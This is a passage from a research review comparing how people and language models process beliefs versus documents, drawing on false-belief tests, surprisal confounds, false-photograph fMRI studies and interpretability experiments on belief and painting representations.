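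With "thinks", the model chose the old location in 94% of false-belief items and 81% of true-belief items, so whether the character had seen the move made a difference of only 13 points. A study that used only these false-belief items would have reported 94% accuracy. With the action wording, the model chose the old location in 54% of false-belief items and 10% of true-belief items, a difference of 44 points. The model was therefore more sensitive to what the character knew when the sentence didn't mention thinking.

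Across the 17 models, instruction training partly corrected the low scores on false-belief items with the action wording. Models trained to reason step by step scored lower on those items than instruction-trained models, and their scores depended more on the wording.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity while it read the passages. For pairs of passages that differed only in the final wording, they subtracted the activity for the action version from the activity for the "thinks" version. They averaged these differences to get a "think vector", then added it to the model's activity on passages from a scenario not used to compute it.

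Adding the vector to action sentences made the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model behave more as if it had read "thinks". Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. Subtracting the vector from "thinks" sentences improved accuracy on true beliefs. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two endings affects the answers, but it doesn't isolate the verb, because "thinks the keys are in the" and "goes to get the keys from the" also differ in whether they describe an action and in the preposition before the answer.

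### A character who can't be wrong

Rivière and colleagues separated the word "thinks" from false belief by keeping the same stories but asking about the character who had moved the object. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The new test sentence is "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the right answer is "fridge" whether or not David saw her do it.

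The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model nevertheless tended to give "garage" the higher probability. Rivière and colleagues estimate that using "thinks" instead of the action wording moved the log-odds by 3.2 points towards the old location, multiplying the odds by about nine. The model could usually identify Marta as the person who had moved the wine, so it had not simply failed to process that part of the story.

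The model also seems to have confused the two characters to some extent. It favoured "garage" more strongly when David had missed the move, although this doesn't affect what Marta thinks. The effect was about 1.4 points, less than half the effect of the verb. A belief item with only one person, such as the Priya story with a conveyor belt in place of the driver, would have no other character's belief for the model to confuse with hers.

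### When the model checks the facts instead

Another set of tests removes the story and asks a model to confirm a belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. One type has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

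The models did much better when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X". The newer models confirmed 95% of false third-person beliefs and 62.6% of false first-person ones, while the older models confirmed 79% and 52.5%. According to a press release on the paper (Nature Asia, 2025), the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on third-person beliefs when those beliefs were false, and models often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. The models' main problem therefore seems to have been a tendency to correct the person asking, so these results are weak evidence of how they would handle a belief item about Priya.

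"Newer" here means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models. Developers have released several generations since, so the percentages don't estimate what current models can do. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the first-person test on 10 open-weight models, including some from 2026. Results still varied widely. With "I believe", Google's Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs, while Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%.

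Nguyen and Salim also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The table gives the average accuracy on true claims minus the average accuracy on false claims for four of the 18 expressions.

| Expression | True − false (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that X" | 50 |
| "I am certain that X" | 49 |
| "I believe that X" | 28 |
| "I seriously doubt that X" | −14 |

In each case the question repeats the user's own words, so a model could answer by copying. But many models checked whether X was true. In a sample of 9,000 written chains of reasoning, 43% relied mainly on fact-checking. When X was false, the fact-checking chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. The reversal for "seriously doubt" fits this explanation, since finding X false gives a model a reason to agree that the user doubts it.

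Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking caused the errors by adding one sentence that told the models to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models were therefore able to answer most of the questions they had got wrong, but had been checking the claim instead of reporting the user's belief.

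The same misunderstanding could make a model do worse on beliefs than on documents, even if it has no particular difficulty with minds. The model might take "Does Anna believe that X?" as a question about whether X is true, but take "Does the note say that X?" as a question about what the note says. Both items should therefore carry the same instruction to report the source's content. Using invented facts, such as the position of a crate, also helps because the model can't check them against what it learned in training.

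### The missing document items

None of these language-model studies put a document in the same frame as the person, so we can't tell from them whether the effects are specific to beliefs. Their materials would need only small additions to test this.

| Study | What it compared | Document item to add |
|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues; Kouwenhoven and colleagues | "David thinks the wine is in the" and an action by David | "The list says the wine is in the", with a list that Marta does or doesn't update |
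| Rivière and colleagues | The same sentences about Marta, who moved the wine | A second list, which Marta writes after the move |
| Suzgun and colleagues | "I believe that X" and "Mary believes that X" | "The note says that X. Does the note say that X?" |
| Nguyen and Salim | 18 first-person expressions, including "was told" and "read online" | "The website says that X. Does the website say that X?" |

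The second list would be especially informative because, like Marta, it can't be out of date. If a model completed "The second list says the wine is in the" with "garage" as often as it did "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the word "thinks" could not be the whole explanation. The model might give the old location whenever it is asked for a source's content. If only Marta's sentence produced the error, the cause could be either the verb or the fact that she is a person.

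Adding "According to Marta" and "According to the second list" would help separate these two possibilities. If an error on the Marta items disappeared with this shared wording, it probably came from "thinks", but if it remained for Marta alone, it would need another explanation. The action wording can't be used for both Marta and the list, because a list can't go to get the wine. The 2026 items about where Tom will look for his keys avoid the hint in "thinks", but they compare a prediction of what someone will do with a report of what is printed on a schedule.

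## Word frequency, sentence structure and difficulty

"She thinks the crate is in bay 3" and "The ledger shows the crate in bay 3" also differ in familiarity, because English speakers say "she thinks" far more often than "the ledger shows". People read familiar wording faster and language models give it a higher probability, so belief items could be easier even if it makes no difference whether the source is an agent.

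### Why common words are easier

People who hear a word on its own identify it faster if it is common, according to *Understanding words in context* (2024). In a sentence, the surrounding words matter too. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* gives the example of "shark", which is easy to predict after a coast guard warns that someone has seen a ..., but not after a zookeeper mentions the lifespan of a .... Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word is:

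surprisal = −log₂ P(word given context)

A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. A drop in probability from 2% to 1% therefore slows readers about as much as a drop from 50% to 25%.

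Word frequency and surprisal overlap, but *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) found that each has its own effect on reading. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) estimated both effects from the eye movements of 45 people reading Spanish. Each extra bit of surprisal increased the time spent on a word by about 1.3%, and each extra letter increased it by 5% to 6%. People also spent less time on common words than on rare ones of the same length and surprisal.

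Language models favour common words because developers train them to give a high probability to whatever word comes next. When the context gives little information about the next word, a model does best in training by giving each word a probability close to its share of the training text. If a story leaves open whether a key is in a box or an urn, a model will probably give "box" a higher probability than "urn".

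### Matching phrases as well as words

Even if "thinks" and "shows" were equally common, the words around them could make one phrase much less probable than the other, so matching the verbs on frequency is not enough to match the test sentences. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the words' surprisals add up.

| Phrase | Surprisal of each word (bits) | Total |
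|---|---|---|
| "she thinks" | she 6, thinks 6 | 12 |
| "the ledger shows" | the 4, ledger 14, shows 5 | 23 |

Here "shows" is slightly easier to predict than "thinks", but the whole phrase with "shows" is 11 bits more surprising because it contains "ledger". The gap shrinks once a story has mentioned a ledger, so a designer should measure the surprisal of each phrase at the end of the actual story.

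A very common phrase may also work as a single unit. According to the linguist Brandt, English-speaking caregivers often say "I think", and children may learn it without separating it into two words. Mandarin-speaking caregivers use such phrases less often, although Mandarin has verbs for thinking. Counting how often "think" occurs would miss this difference.

These effects are fairly small for a single word. If the Spanish estimate also applies to English, 10 extra bits would add about 34 milliseconds to a word that normally takes 250. In the film experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people judged false beliefs 80 to 274 milliseconds faster than false notes, so one surprising word in the test sentence is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. A written story has many more words, so the effects could add up.

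### Correcting a model's score for the answer word

The answer words can also bias a comparison. The log-odds score is the surprisal of the alternative minus the surprisal of the answer that matches the source's content, so it is higher when the matching answer is the more common word.

In an invented belief item, Priya thinks a key is in the box, but Omar has moved it to the urn. In the document item, a list gives the key's location as the urn, but Omar has moved it to the box. Researchers can correct the scores by giving the model the same test sentences after a neutral story that mentions the key and both containers but not the key's location. Subtracting the neutral score removes the model's existing bias toward "box" or "urn".

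| | Belief item, answer "box" | Document item, answer "urn" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "box" and "urn" after the story | 0.48 and 0.03 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Log-odds score | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of "box" and "urn" after the neutral story | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.16 and 0.04 |
| Neutral score | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected score | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |

The uncorrected scores suggest that the model is much better at beliefs, but the corrected ones show that both stories moved it by the same amount. Swapping the containers in a second version of each item would give the same result, since the average score would be 2 for both beliefs and documents.

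The subtraction assumes that a model's preference for a word and the evidence in the story add up on the log-odds scale, as they would if the model combined them according to probability theory. A model may not do this. The neutral story can also introduce its own bias, for example if the model favours the container mentioned last. Using several neutral stories and reversing the order of the containers would reduce this risk.

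Some biases remain whatever neutral story the designer chooses. The word "thinks" makes models more likely to choose an object's old location, and the subtraction doesn't remove this bias because the neutral story has no old location. The subtraction also can't correct for a belief story that is longer or harder to follow than the document story, because the neutral story doesn't contain the difficult sentences.

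In studies with people, researchers usually estimate how much surprisal slows reading and subtract that amount. But in *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, surprisal affected reading less when people did a memory task at the same time. If document stories are harder to hold in memory, a correction based on ordinary reading may be too large for them.

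### The most widely used stories

Many brain-imaging studies use stories from *People thinking about thinking people* (Saxe and Kanwisher, 2003). Its first experiment compared false-belief stories with stories about hidden physical events, such as water boiling away overnight. Only the belief stories involved a false representation, so Saxe and Kanwisher wrote 12 new belief stories and 12 stories about photographs and similar documents for a second experiment. In one belief story, John tells Emily that he has a Porsche. His car is a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. The photograph stories include the one about the apple that falls while the film develops.

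The stories averaged 32 words. Participants had 10 seconds to read each one and 4 seconds to complete a sentence about it by choosing one of two words. Half the sentences were about the belief or photograph and half about what had really happened, so participants couldn't rely on always giving the outdated answer.

The temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain responded more to belief stories than to photograph stories. In seven people whose temporo-parietal junction Saxe and Kanwisher had located in the first experiment, activity there rose by 1.6% for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories, compared with looking at a blank screen. Participants took 2.6 seconds to answer questions about beliefs and 2.8 seconds to answer questions about photographs. Saxe and Kanwisher concluded that the stronger response was not due to belief stories being harder.

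They also checked whether the area responds to any mention of a person. Stories about people's appearance, including one about a very tall student, produced no more activity than stories about objects, but stories about what people wanted did produce more.

The belief and photograph stories differ in wording. The Porsche story has two named people and an explicit statement that Emily believed John. The apple story has no people and begins with a passive, "A photograph was taken". Matching the number of words doesn't remove these differences. Researchers still use the materials; for example, *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* used a version of them to map areas involved in theory of mind.

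### Grammar and memory load

*False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) examined an expanded set of 24 belief and 24 photograph stories, including most of the originals. Fifteen adults read them one word at a time, pressing a button to reveal each word. After each story they answered one question about the belief or photograph and one about reality. They also took a working-memory test in which they read sentences aloud and then recalled the last word of each.

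The table shows some of the differences in grammar. A clause here is a unit with a subject and a predicate.

| Average | Belief stories | Photograph stories |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses per story | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Words per sentence | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Passive clauses per sentence | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Relative clauses per sentence | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Adjectives per clause | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Photograph stories had about one passive each, while belief stories had about one for every five stories. Belief stories had more clauses, and more of them were complex. Callejas and colleagues conclude that grammar doesn't explain the results, because belief stories appeared harder on about as many measures as photograph stories did. This argument is weak because one large difference can matter more than several small ones.

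For the 24 original stories, people took about 9% longer to read the photograph stories than the belief stories. They also took longer to answer questions about the photograph stories (3,318 milliseconds versus 2,800) and were less accurate (85.1% versus 91.4%). Questions about what a photograph showed were the hardest.

People answered questions about belief stories faster than questions about photograph stories, even though the belief questions had more complex clauses on average (1.38, compared with 0.17). Grammar therefore can't easily explain the advantage for beliefs. If anything, the wording of the questions probably hid part of it.

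Callejas and colleagues offer an explanation based on working memory. People have a lot of practice thinking about beliefs, so they may store a belief story in a form that makes it easy to answer different questions. Photograph stories would then place a greater load on memory. Other experiments, unrelated to minds, found that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as memory load rises. The area could therefore respond less to photograph stories even if it had no special role in reasoning about beliefs.

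This undermines Saxe and Kanwisher's argument about difficulty. They inferred from slower answers about photographs that difficulty could not explain the stronger response to beliefs, but a harder task may produce a weaker response in this brain area.

The evidence that photograph stories make particular demands on memory is less convincing. People with better working memory were more accurate on questions about what a photograph showed, with a correlation of 0.53, while accuracy on the other three types of question was not reliably correlated with working memory. With only 15 readers, however, the 95% confidence interval for the photograph correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.82. People with better working memory also answered all four types of question faster, so the response times give no reason to single out photographs.

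The animation experiment that German and Cohen discuss doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the stories. In it, Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006, *Reading minds versus following rules*) showed 12 adults films of a girl and a chocolate bar that moves between two boxes. Participants first followed a rule, choosing the last box if the girl was facing the boxes at the end and the first box if she had turned away. Later, they watched the same films and asked themselves where the girl thought the chocolate was. The correct answers were the same under both instructions.

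The films were identical, so word frequency and grammar can't have caused the right temporo-parietal junction's stronger response to beliefs. A lighter memory load might have caused it, since people responded faster once they thought about the girl's belief. But Saxe and colleagues found that activity in areas that help people choose between competing responses did not fall more than it did for a control rule, so activity there gave no sign that thinking about beliefs made the task less demanding. This counts against the working-memory explanation, though choosing a response is not the same as holding information in memory.

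Callejas and colleagues also describe a case where better control stories removed a dissociation. In a 1999 study, patients with damage to the right side of the brain had difficulty with stories about minds but not with the control stories. In 2008, Tompkins and colleagues kept those stories about minds but wrote new controls that were closer to them in linguistic difficulty. Their patients did worse than healthy people overall, but had no special difficulty with the stories about minds.

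### What predicts the response to each story

*fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task* (Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2011) described belief and photograph stories as similar in general difficulty. The researchers scanned 62 people reading 20 stories of each kind and calculated how strongly each brain area responded to each story. They looked for features of the stories that predicted these responses.

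They coded 19 features of the stories, 13 of them linguistic, such as the number of words, negations and words before the main verb. Others included the number of people in the story and how much the story made a separate group of readers think about someone's thoughts or feelings. A statistical procedure added features to the prediction one at a time, starting with the most useful, and dropped any that stopped contributing. It could also select story type (belief or photograph) as a predictor. The table shows the areas for which it found a predictor.

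| Brain area | Feature chosen | Variation between stories explained |
|---|---|---|
| Right temporo-parietal junction | Belief or photograph story | 47% |
| Left temporo-parietal junction | Belief or photograph story | 33% |
| Precuneus, near the midline at the back of the brain | Number of people | 52% |
| Right posterior superior temporal sulcus | How much readers thought about someone's thoughts or feelings | 45% |
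| Right temporal pole | Number of words | 26% |

In the temporo-parietal junction, none of the linguistic features improved the prediction of the response once the type of story was included. This is evidence that the coded features don't explain the stronger response to beliefs. In the precuneus, by contrast, the number of people in the story predicted the response better than the type of story did.

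Dodell-Feder and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such contrasts. Belief stories usually mention more people, so story type and number of people largely carry the same information. The procedure attributes the whole effect to whichever predictor fits slightly better at the start, so a small difference between two areas can produce quite different results. If every belief story mentioned two people and every photograph story none, no analysis could separate the two effects.

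The same warning applies to the temporo-parietal junction, where effects attributed to the type of story may be partly due to the number of people in it. Saxe and Kanwisher's stories about people's appearance make this less likely, because the area did not respond to a person whose thoughts were irrelevant.

The effect attributed to story type also includes the effects of any differences that nobody coded. For example, Dodell-Feder and colleagues did not count passives, although the photograph stories in the expanded set contained many. They also did not code temporal-change cues or measure word frequency. Their closest measure to word frequency was a reading-ease score based on sentence length and syllables per word, which reflects frequency only to the extent that common words are short. Callejas and colleagues did not measure word frequency at all.

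Individual stories of the same kind also produced very different responses. The belief story that produced the strongest response in the right temporo-parietal junction was about Sarah, whose sister borrows her shoes and puts them back in a different place. The weakest response was to a belief story about Jeff, who is colour-blind and puts on a pink shirt instead of a white one. A photograph story about a traffic camera and a repainted car produced a stronger response than the story about Jeff.

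The type of question after the story might explain part of this. The strongest belief story came with a statement about what Sarah assumed, and the strongest photograph story came with one about what the camera showed. The weakest story of each kind came with a statement about reality. Four stories are too few to establish a pattern, but the 19 features did not include the type of question.

### Belief stories and the brain's language areas

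Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) did include surprisal in their analysis in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*. They scanned 151 people and used a separate task to locate five language areas on the left side of each person's brain. These areas responded more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories, as one might expect if they took part in reasoning about minds.

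Shain and colleagues then controlled for linguistic differences between the stories, including surprisal and the effort of connecting words that are far apart. In "The photograph that the tourist took in June faded", the reader has to connect "photograph" with "faded" across six other words. The controls reduced the difference between belief and photograph stories by 84%, according to their summary of the study.

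If belief stories consistently have higher surprisal, controlling for surprisal may also remove part of a real effect of belief, for the same reason that Dodell-Feder and colleagues could not separate people from beliefs. Shain and colleagues avoided this problem with a test in which the participants also watched a short Pixar film without words. The language areas responded no more to scenes likely to make viewers think about a character's thoughts than to other scenes. A poster by Shain and colleagues shows that the areas usually associated with theory of mind responded more to such scenes, as well as to the belief stories.

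The study is strong evidence that wording can create a difference in how the brain responds to belief and photograph stories. The film suggests that wording is not the only reason theory-of-mind areas respond to minds. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* supports this with data from 43 people, whose theory-of-mind areas followed mental content in both spoken stories and films without language, but followed a factual text only weakly. However, neither study tested documents without using words, so it is unclear how much of the difference between beliefs and documents would remain if the wording were the same.

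The results also show why it is hard to match stories on "difficulty". Shain and colleagues' analysis implies that belief stories probably place greater demands on the language areas, but participants in Callejas and colleagues' study read them faster. Matching the stories on reading time could still leave a difference in surprisal, and matching them on surprisal could leave a difference in memory load.

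### Why a result must hold across stories

Experimenters usually test whether an effect would recur with different participants, but they also need to know whether it would recur with different stories. Suppose a study has 10 pairs of belief and document stories. In eight pairs, people respond equally fast to both. In the other two, an awkward phrase in the document story slows them by 200 milliseconds. On average, people then respond 40 milliseconds faster to the belief stories, and nearly every participant may show this difference because they all read the same phrases. Testing more people makes the result look more certain, although it comes from only two pairs.

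With the 10 pairs as the sample, the average is still 40 milliseconds, but its standard error is 27 milliseconds. The average is therefore only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is too little to conclude that new pairs would show the effect. Dodell-Feder and colleagues use Clark's 1973 term "fixed-effects fallacy" for the mistake of generalising to all items of a type without making this check.

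In research on nouns and verbs, for example, two brain areas responded differently to the two types of word when the researchers averaged over participants. When they treated the words as a sample, only the difference in the temporal lobe was reliable. The difference in the frontal lobe seems to have depended on the particular nouns and verbs in the experiment.

In the areas associated with theory of mind, the stronger response to belief stories than to photograph stories also held across stories, so it is not due to one or two unusual stories. In the right temporo-parietal junction, the difference was 6.1 times its standard error across stories. Several other areas, including the left temporal pole, showed a difference across participants but not across stories.

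This check can't detect a confound that all the stories share. If every photograph story contains a passive and no belief story does, the effect of the passive will hold across stories too. Dodell-Feder and colleagues note that their results generalise only to stories like the ones they used, which contained few true beliefs, desires or emotions. They suggest taking random passages from published short stories to get a more representative sample.

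The number of different stories matters even more in experiments with language models. A model normally gives the same probabilities each time it is given the same passage, so repeating an item adds no information. Having many versions of one story helps less than it seems, because an odd word or an unlikely location can affect them all. Trott and colleagues' passages come from only 12 scenarios, so they provide only 12 independent cases for testing whether a result would hold for new stories.

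## Beliefs and depictions inside language models

Using more stories and better-matched words makes a difference between the belief and document scores easier to interpret. It helps less when the scores are equal, because a language model could answer the two kinds of question correctly through quite different computations. Researchers can examine these computations directly, since they can record and change any number the model computes while answering.

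### Reading a colour from a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each word, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In a model with about 3 billion parameters, each list has two or three thousand entries. To find out whether a list contains a particular piece of information, researchers train a classifier, a simple program that learns to guess the information from the numbers.

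Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used items in which one object has two colours. For example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the item ends "Consider the cup". They recorded the activations at the last word of 240 such items, trained one classifier to give the real colour and another to give the painted one, and tested each on items left out of its training. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the classifiers got 96% of the real colours and 94% of the painted ones right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four possible colours.

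Classifiers also work on ordinary false-belief stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues on two 7-billion-parameter models, in which classifiers could identify both the character's belief and the real state of the world.

A successful classifier doesn't show that the model uses the information. In a companion paper on belief and reality, Steele and colleagues trained a classifier on activations at the colour word. It perfectly distinguished colours in sentences about a belief from colours in sentences about reality, but it could have done so just because the words before the colour were different.

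### Swapping part of the activity

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. They run the model on two inputs, a target whose answer is "blue" and a donor whose answer is "red". They copy a small part of the donor's activations into the target run at one word and let the model finish. If the model now answers "red", the copied part helps determine the answer.

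In symbols,

new activations = target + P(donor − target)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a few directions out of the thousands available. Suppose a list had just two entries, (3, 5) in the target and (7, 1) in the donor, and the subspace was the first entry. The new list would be (7, 5). In a real model, each direction usually combines many entries. A procedure called Distributed Alignment Search looks for the directions whose exchange changes the answer most reliably, while the model itself stays the same.

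The search keeps whichever directions change the answer, so the evidence for a special subspace is how much better they do than a random direction. In Qwen, copying along a random direction changed the answer to the painted colour in 58% of new items, because copying along any direction transfers some information about the donor's colour. One learned direction changed it in 88% of items, two in 97% and four in 100%, which is 42 percentage points above the random direction.

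### One subspace for many contexts

Steele and colleagues used nine kinds of context: a belief, reported speech, a painting, a film, a dream, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical ("If things were different") and a possibility ("Possibly"). Many theories of meaning treat these separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that they all involve one operation, in which the speaker opens a partial world and describes objects in it. Steele and colleagues wanted to know which account fits language models better.

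They trained a subspace to control answers in one context, then used the same directions to swap activations in another. These swap experiments covered belief, painting, the past, hypotheticals and possibilities. The result is a transfer index:

index = (transferred − random) / (own − random)

Each term is the percentage of answers that a swap changes. "Own" refers to the context in which the subspace was trained, and "random" to a random subspace of the same size. If the percentages were 80 for transferred, 30 for random and 100 for own, the index would be (80 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 0.71.

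| Model | Answers changed by a transferred swap | Index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The three models come from unrelated families. Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three models reached that threshold on average, although Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one run below it. A subspace trained on the past also controlled answers about the future, which was not one of the original contexts.

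Painting was a partial exception, because in all three models subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well to other contexts than subspaces trained elsewhere did. This matters for comparing beliefs with documents, because painting was the only document among the five contexts. Only two of the 20 ordered pairs of contexts connect belief with painting. If those two had an index of 0.4 and the other 18 an index of 0.77, the average would still be 0.73. In Qwen every pair exceeded the random level, so belief and painting share some of the mechanism, but the average can't show how much.

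Steele and colleagues sorted the nine contexts into four groups by meaning: belief with reported speech, hypotheticals with possibilities, the past with yesterday, and painting with films and dreams. A classifier trained to recognise one context was right 89% to 92% of the time on another context from the same group, but only 53% to 76% on one from a different group. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from other contexts outside its group. Steele and colleagues conclude that belief has no special status in these models.

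### A store for the colour and a switch for the context

The companion paper examines how a model keeps someone's belief separate from reality. In its simplest items, the text states the belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". In others, the model has to infer it. For instance, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so "Carol thinks the cup is" should end in "blue".

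Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other type. In models without instruction training, a swap in either subspace had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other type of belief as on the type it was trained on. The two types therefore seem to share a store, which they call a value slot. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the figure was 47% from stated to inferred beliefs and 89% in the other direction.

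Only the inferred beliefs depended on who saw what. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the models changed their answer in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what to a stated belief left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. A small test of GPT-4o mini suggests that later evidence can override a stated belief. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character later saw someone repaint the object, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when the character missed the repainting.

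The model stores the colour without recording whose it is. A subspace trained at the colour word on questions about belief kept 87% to 95% of its effect when applied to questions about reality. The classifier separated the two perfectly at that word, but the part of the activations that controls the answer is almost the same for both.

The separation appears later, at the end of the question. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. Given just "The cup is", the models usually answer "red". The donor is now a sentence about someone's belief that a different object is green. With the directions copied from it, the model answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, in every case. It would have answered "green" if the directions carried a colour. They seem to work as a switch that selects which colour the model retrieves, which Steele and colleagues call a router.

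Models from three families have different routers for belief and reality. Using one router in place of the other produced at most 28% of the correct router's effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random subspace changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the router's directions and that the search did not merely find an unusual way to disturb the model.

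Researchers don't yet know whether belief and painting have separate routers. The transfer between contexts suggests that their routers overlap, but the test with a differently coloured donor is stricter, and it completely separated "believes" from "used to believe", even though both are beliefs. A router trained to distinguish two contexts tends to isolate whatever differs between them, so a strict test of belief and painting could also find a separation that had nothing to do with minds.

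The differently coloured donor also helps interpret the transfer index. A subspace that simply carried the colour would transfer between contexts, because "green" is the same word in a belief and a painting. For paintings compared with reality, Steele and colleagues found the donor's colour in at most 13% of answers from three Qwen models, so a subspace of this kind is an unlikely explanation for paintings in Qwen. This is less clear for the other contexts and model families.

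### What "Anna believes" and "in the painting" don't share

The belief and painting items differ in several ways besides whether the source has a mind. The table also includes reported speech and a possible item about a label.

| Sentence | Person as subject | Clause after a reporting verb | Agent as source | Meant to match reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna believes the cup is green" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
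| "Anna says the cup is green" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| "In the painting, the cup is green" | No | No | No | Not necessarily |
| "The label says the cup is green" | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Belief sentences and reported speech both have a human subject, a reporting verb and a full clause. A classifier that recognised belief sentences purely by their human subject would do perfectly on reported speech and fail on paintings, even if the model had no special way of representing minds. The same grouping would appear if the model did represent Anna as an agent, since she is one in both sentences. The classifier result therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is picking up grammar or agency. It also isn't evidence about the swaps, because reported speech was not among the five contexts in those experiments.

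The label could help separate the explanations. If it grouped with belief and speech, the cause would probably be the grammar or the aim of describing reality. If it grouped with the painting, the lack of an agent would be a better explanation.

Paintings, unlike most documents, can also be fictional. An artist can paint a blue cup green on purpose without making an error, whereas Anna is mistaken if she believes the blue cup is green. Paintings, films and dreams may have grouped together because they can all depart from reality without error. If so, a photograph, note or sign might have behaved more like a belief. Format could also explain the grouping, since paintings and films are visual and a belief need not be.

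Grammar may also help explain painting's weaker transfer. "In the painting, the cup is green" has the same structure as "In reality, the cup is blue", so a subspace that distinguishes them has to rely on the words "painting" and "reality". A subspace trained on "Anna believes" can also rely on the human subject and the reporting verb. The two subspaces might therefore differ because their training sentences contained different cues.

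### How stated colours can hide an effect of agency

Every item in the main comparison states the colour, so the model only has to find the colour that goes with the right label. "Anna believes" serves as a label just as "in the painting" or "yesterday" does. The model doesn't need to work out what Anna saw, whether she would change her mind or what she might do next. Even a model with special machinery for all of these could answer without using it. The high transfer from belief to the past fits this reading, since a past time is neither an agent nor a document.

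Steele and colleagues also tested paintings whose colours the text did not state, so the model had to infer them from which source the painting depicted. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on inferred beliefs kept 99.6% of its effect when applied to inferred paintings. But this was measured at the colour word, where a subspace trained on beliefs also controls answers about reality, so it is weak evidence that models treat beliefs and paintings alike. Comparing stated and inferred content is more informative. Transfer across contexts was 88% when both subspaces came from the same type of content and 72% when one came from stated and the other from inferred content. Inference may therefore leave a trace that beliefs and paintings share, although this evidence comes from only one model.

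The questions also asked only for a colour. In a separate experiment, the text said that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One subspace in Qwen changed the colour the model reported in every item but never its answer about who got the object. Another changed who got the object in every item and the reported colour in 32%. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the subspace for reported colours also changed who got the object in 49% of items. If a model can use different machinery to report a colour and to draw a conclusion from it, beliefs and paintings could share the machinery for reports but not for conclusions. The obvious conclusion to draw from an agent's belief is where she will look or what she will reach for.

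### The controls on wording

Steele and colleagues checked whether their results depended on particular sentences or on colour.

| Control | Result | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Four wordings for each of the nine contexts | Classifiers read the colour in the context correctly 69–84% of the time, compared with 25–27% after the researchers shuffled the labels | The information depends on one fixed sentence |
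| A painting router tested with "shows", "depicts" and "according to" | The model gave the painted colour 98–100% of the time | The router works only with "in the painting" |
| A belief router tested with "reckons" and "is convinced" | It still selected the believed colour, and the donor's colour almost never appeared | The router works only with "believes" |
| Hair, wealth, height and other properties in place of colour | A classifier that separated films from reality was right 83% of the time in Qwen and 89% in Pythia on new properties | The code is specific to colour |

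The controls with new verbs each used only one Qwen model, but they show that a router can persist when the verb changes. However, "shows" and "depicts" always appeared with a painting, and "reckons" and "is convinced" with a person. "According to" fits both sources, but only the painting items used it. A difference between "Anna reckons" and "the painting depicts" could therefore come from either the verb or the source. The experiments with "thinks" showed that a change in wording alone can change models' answers substantially.

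### Photographs and other documents as controls

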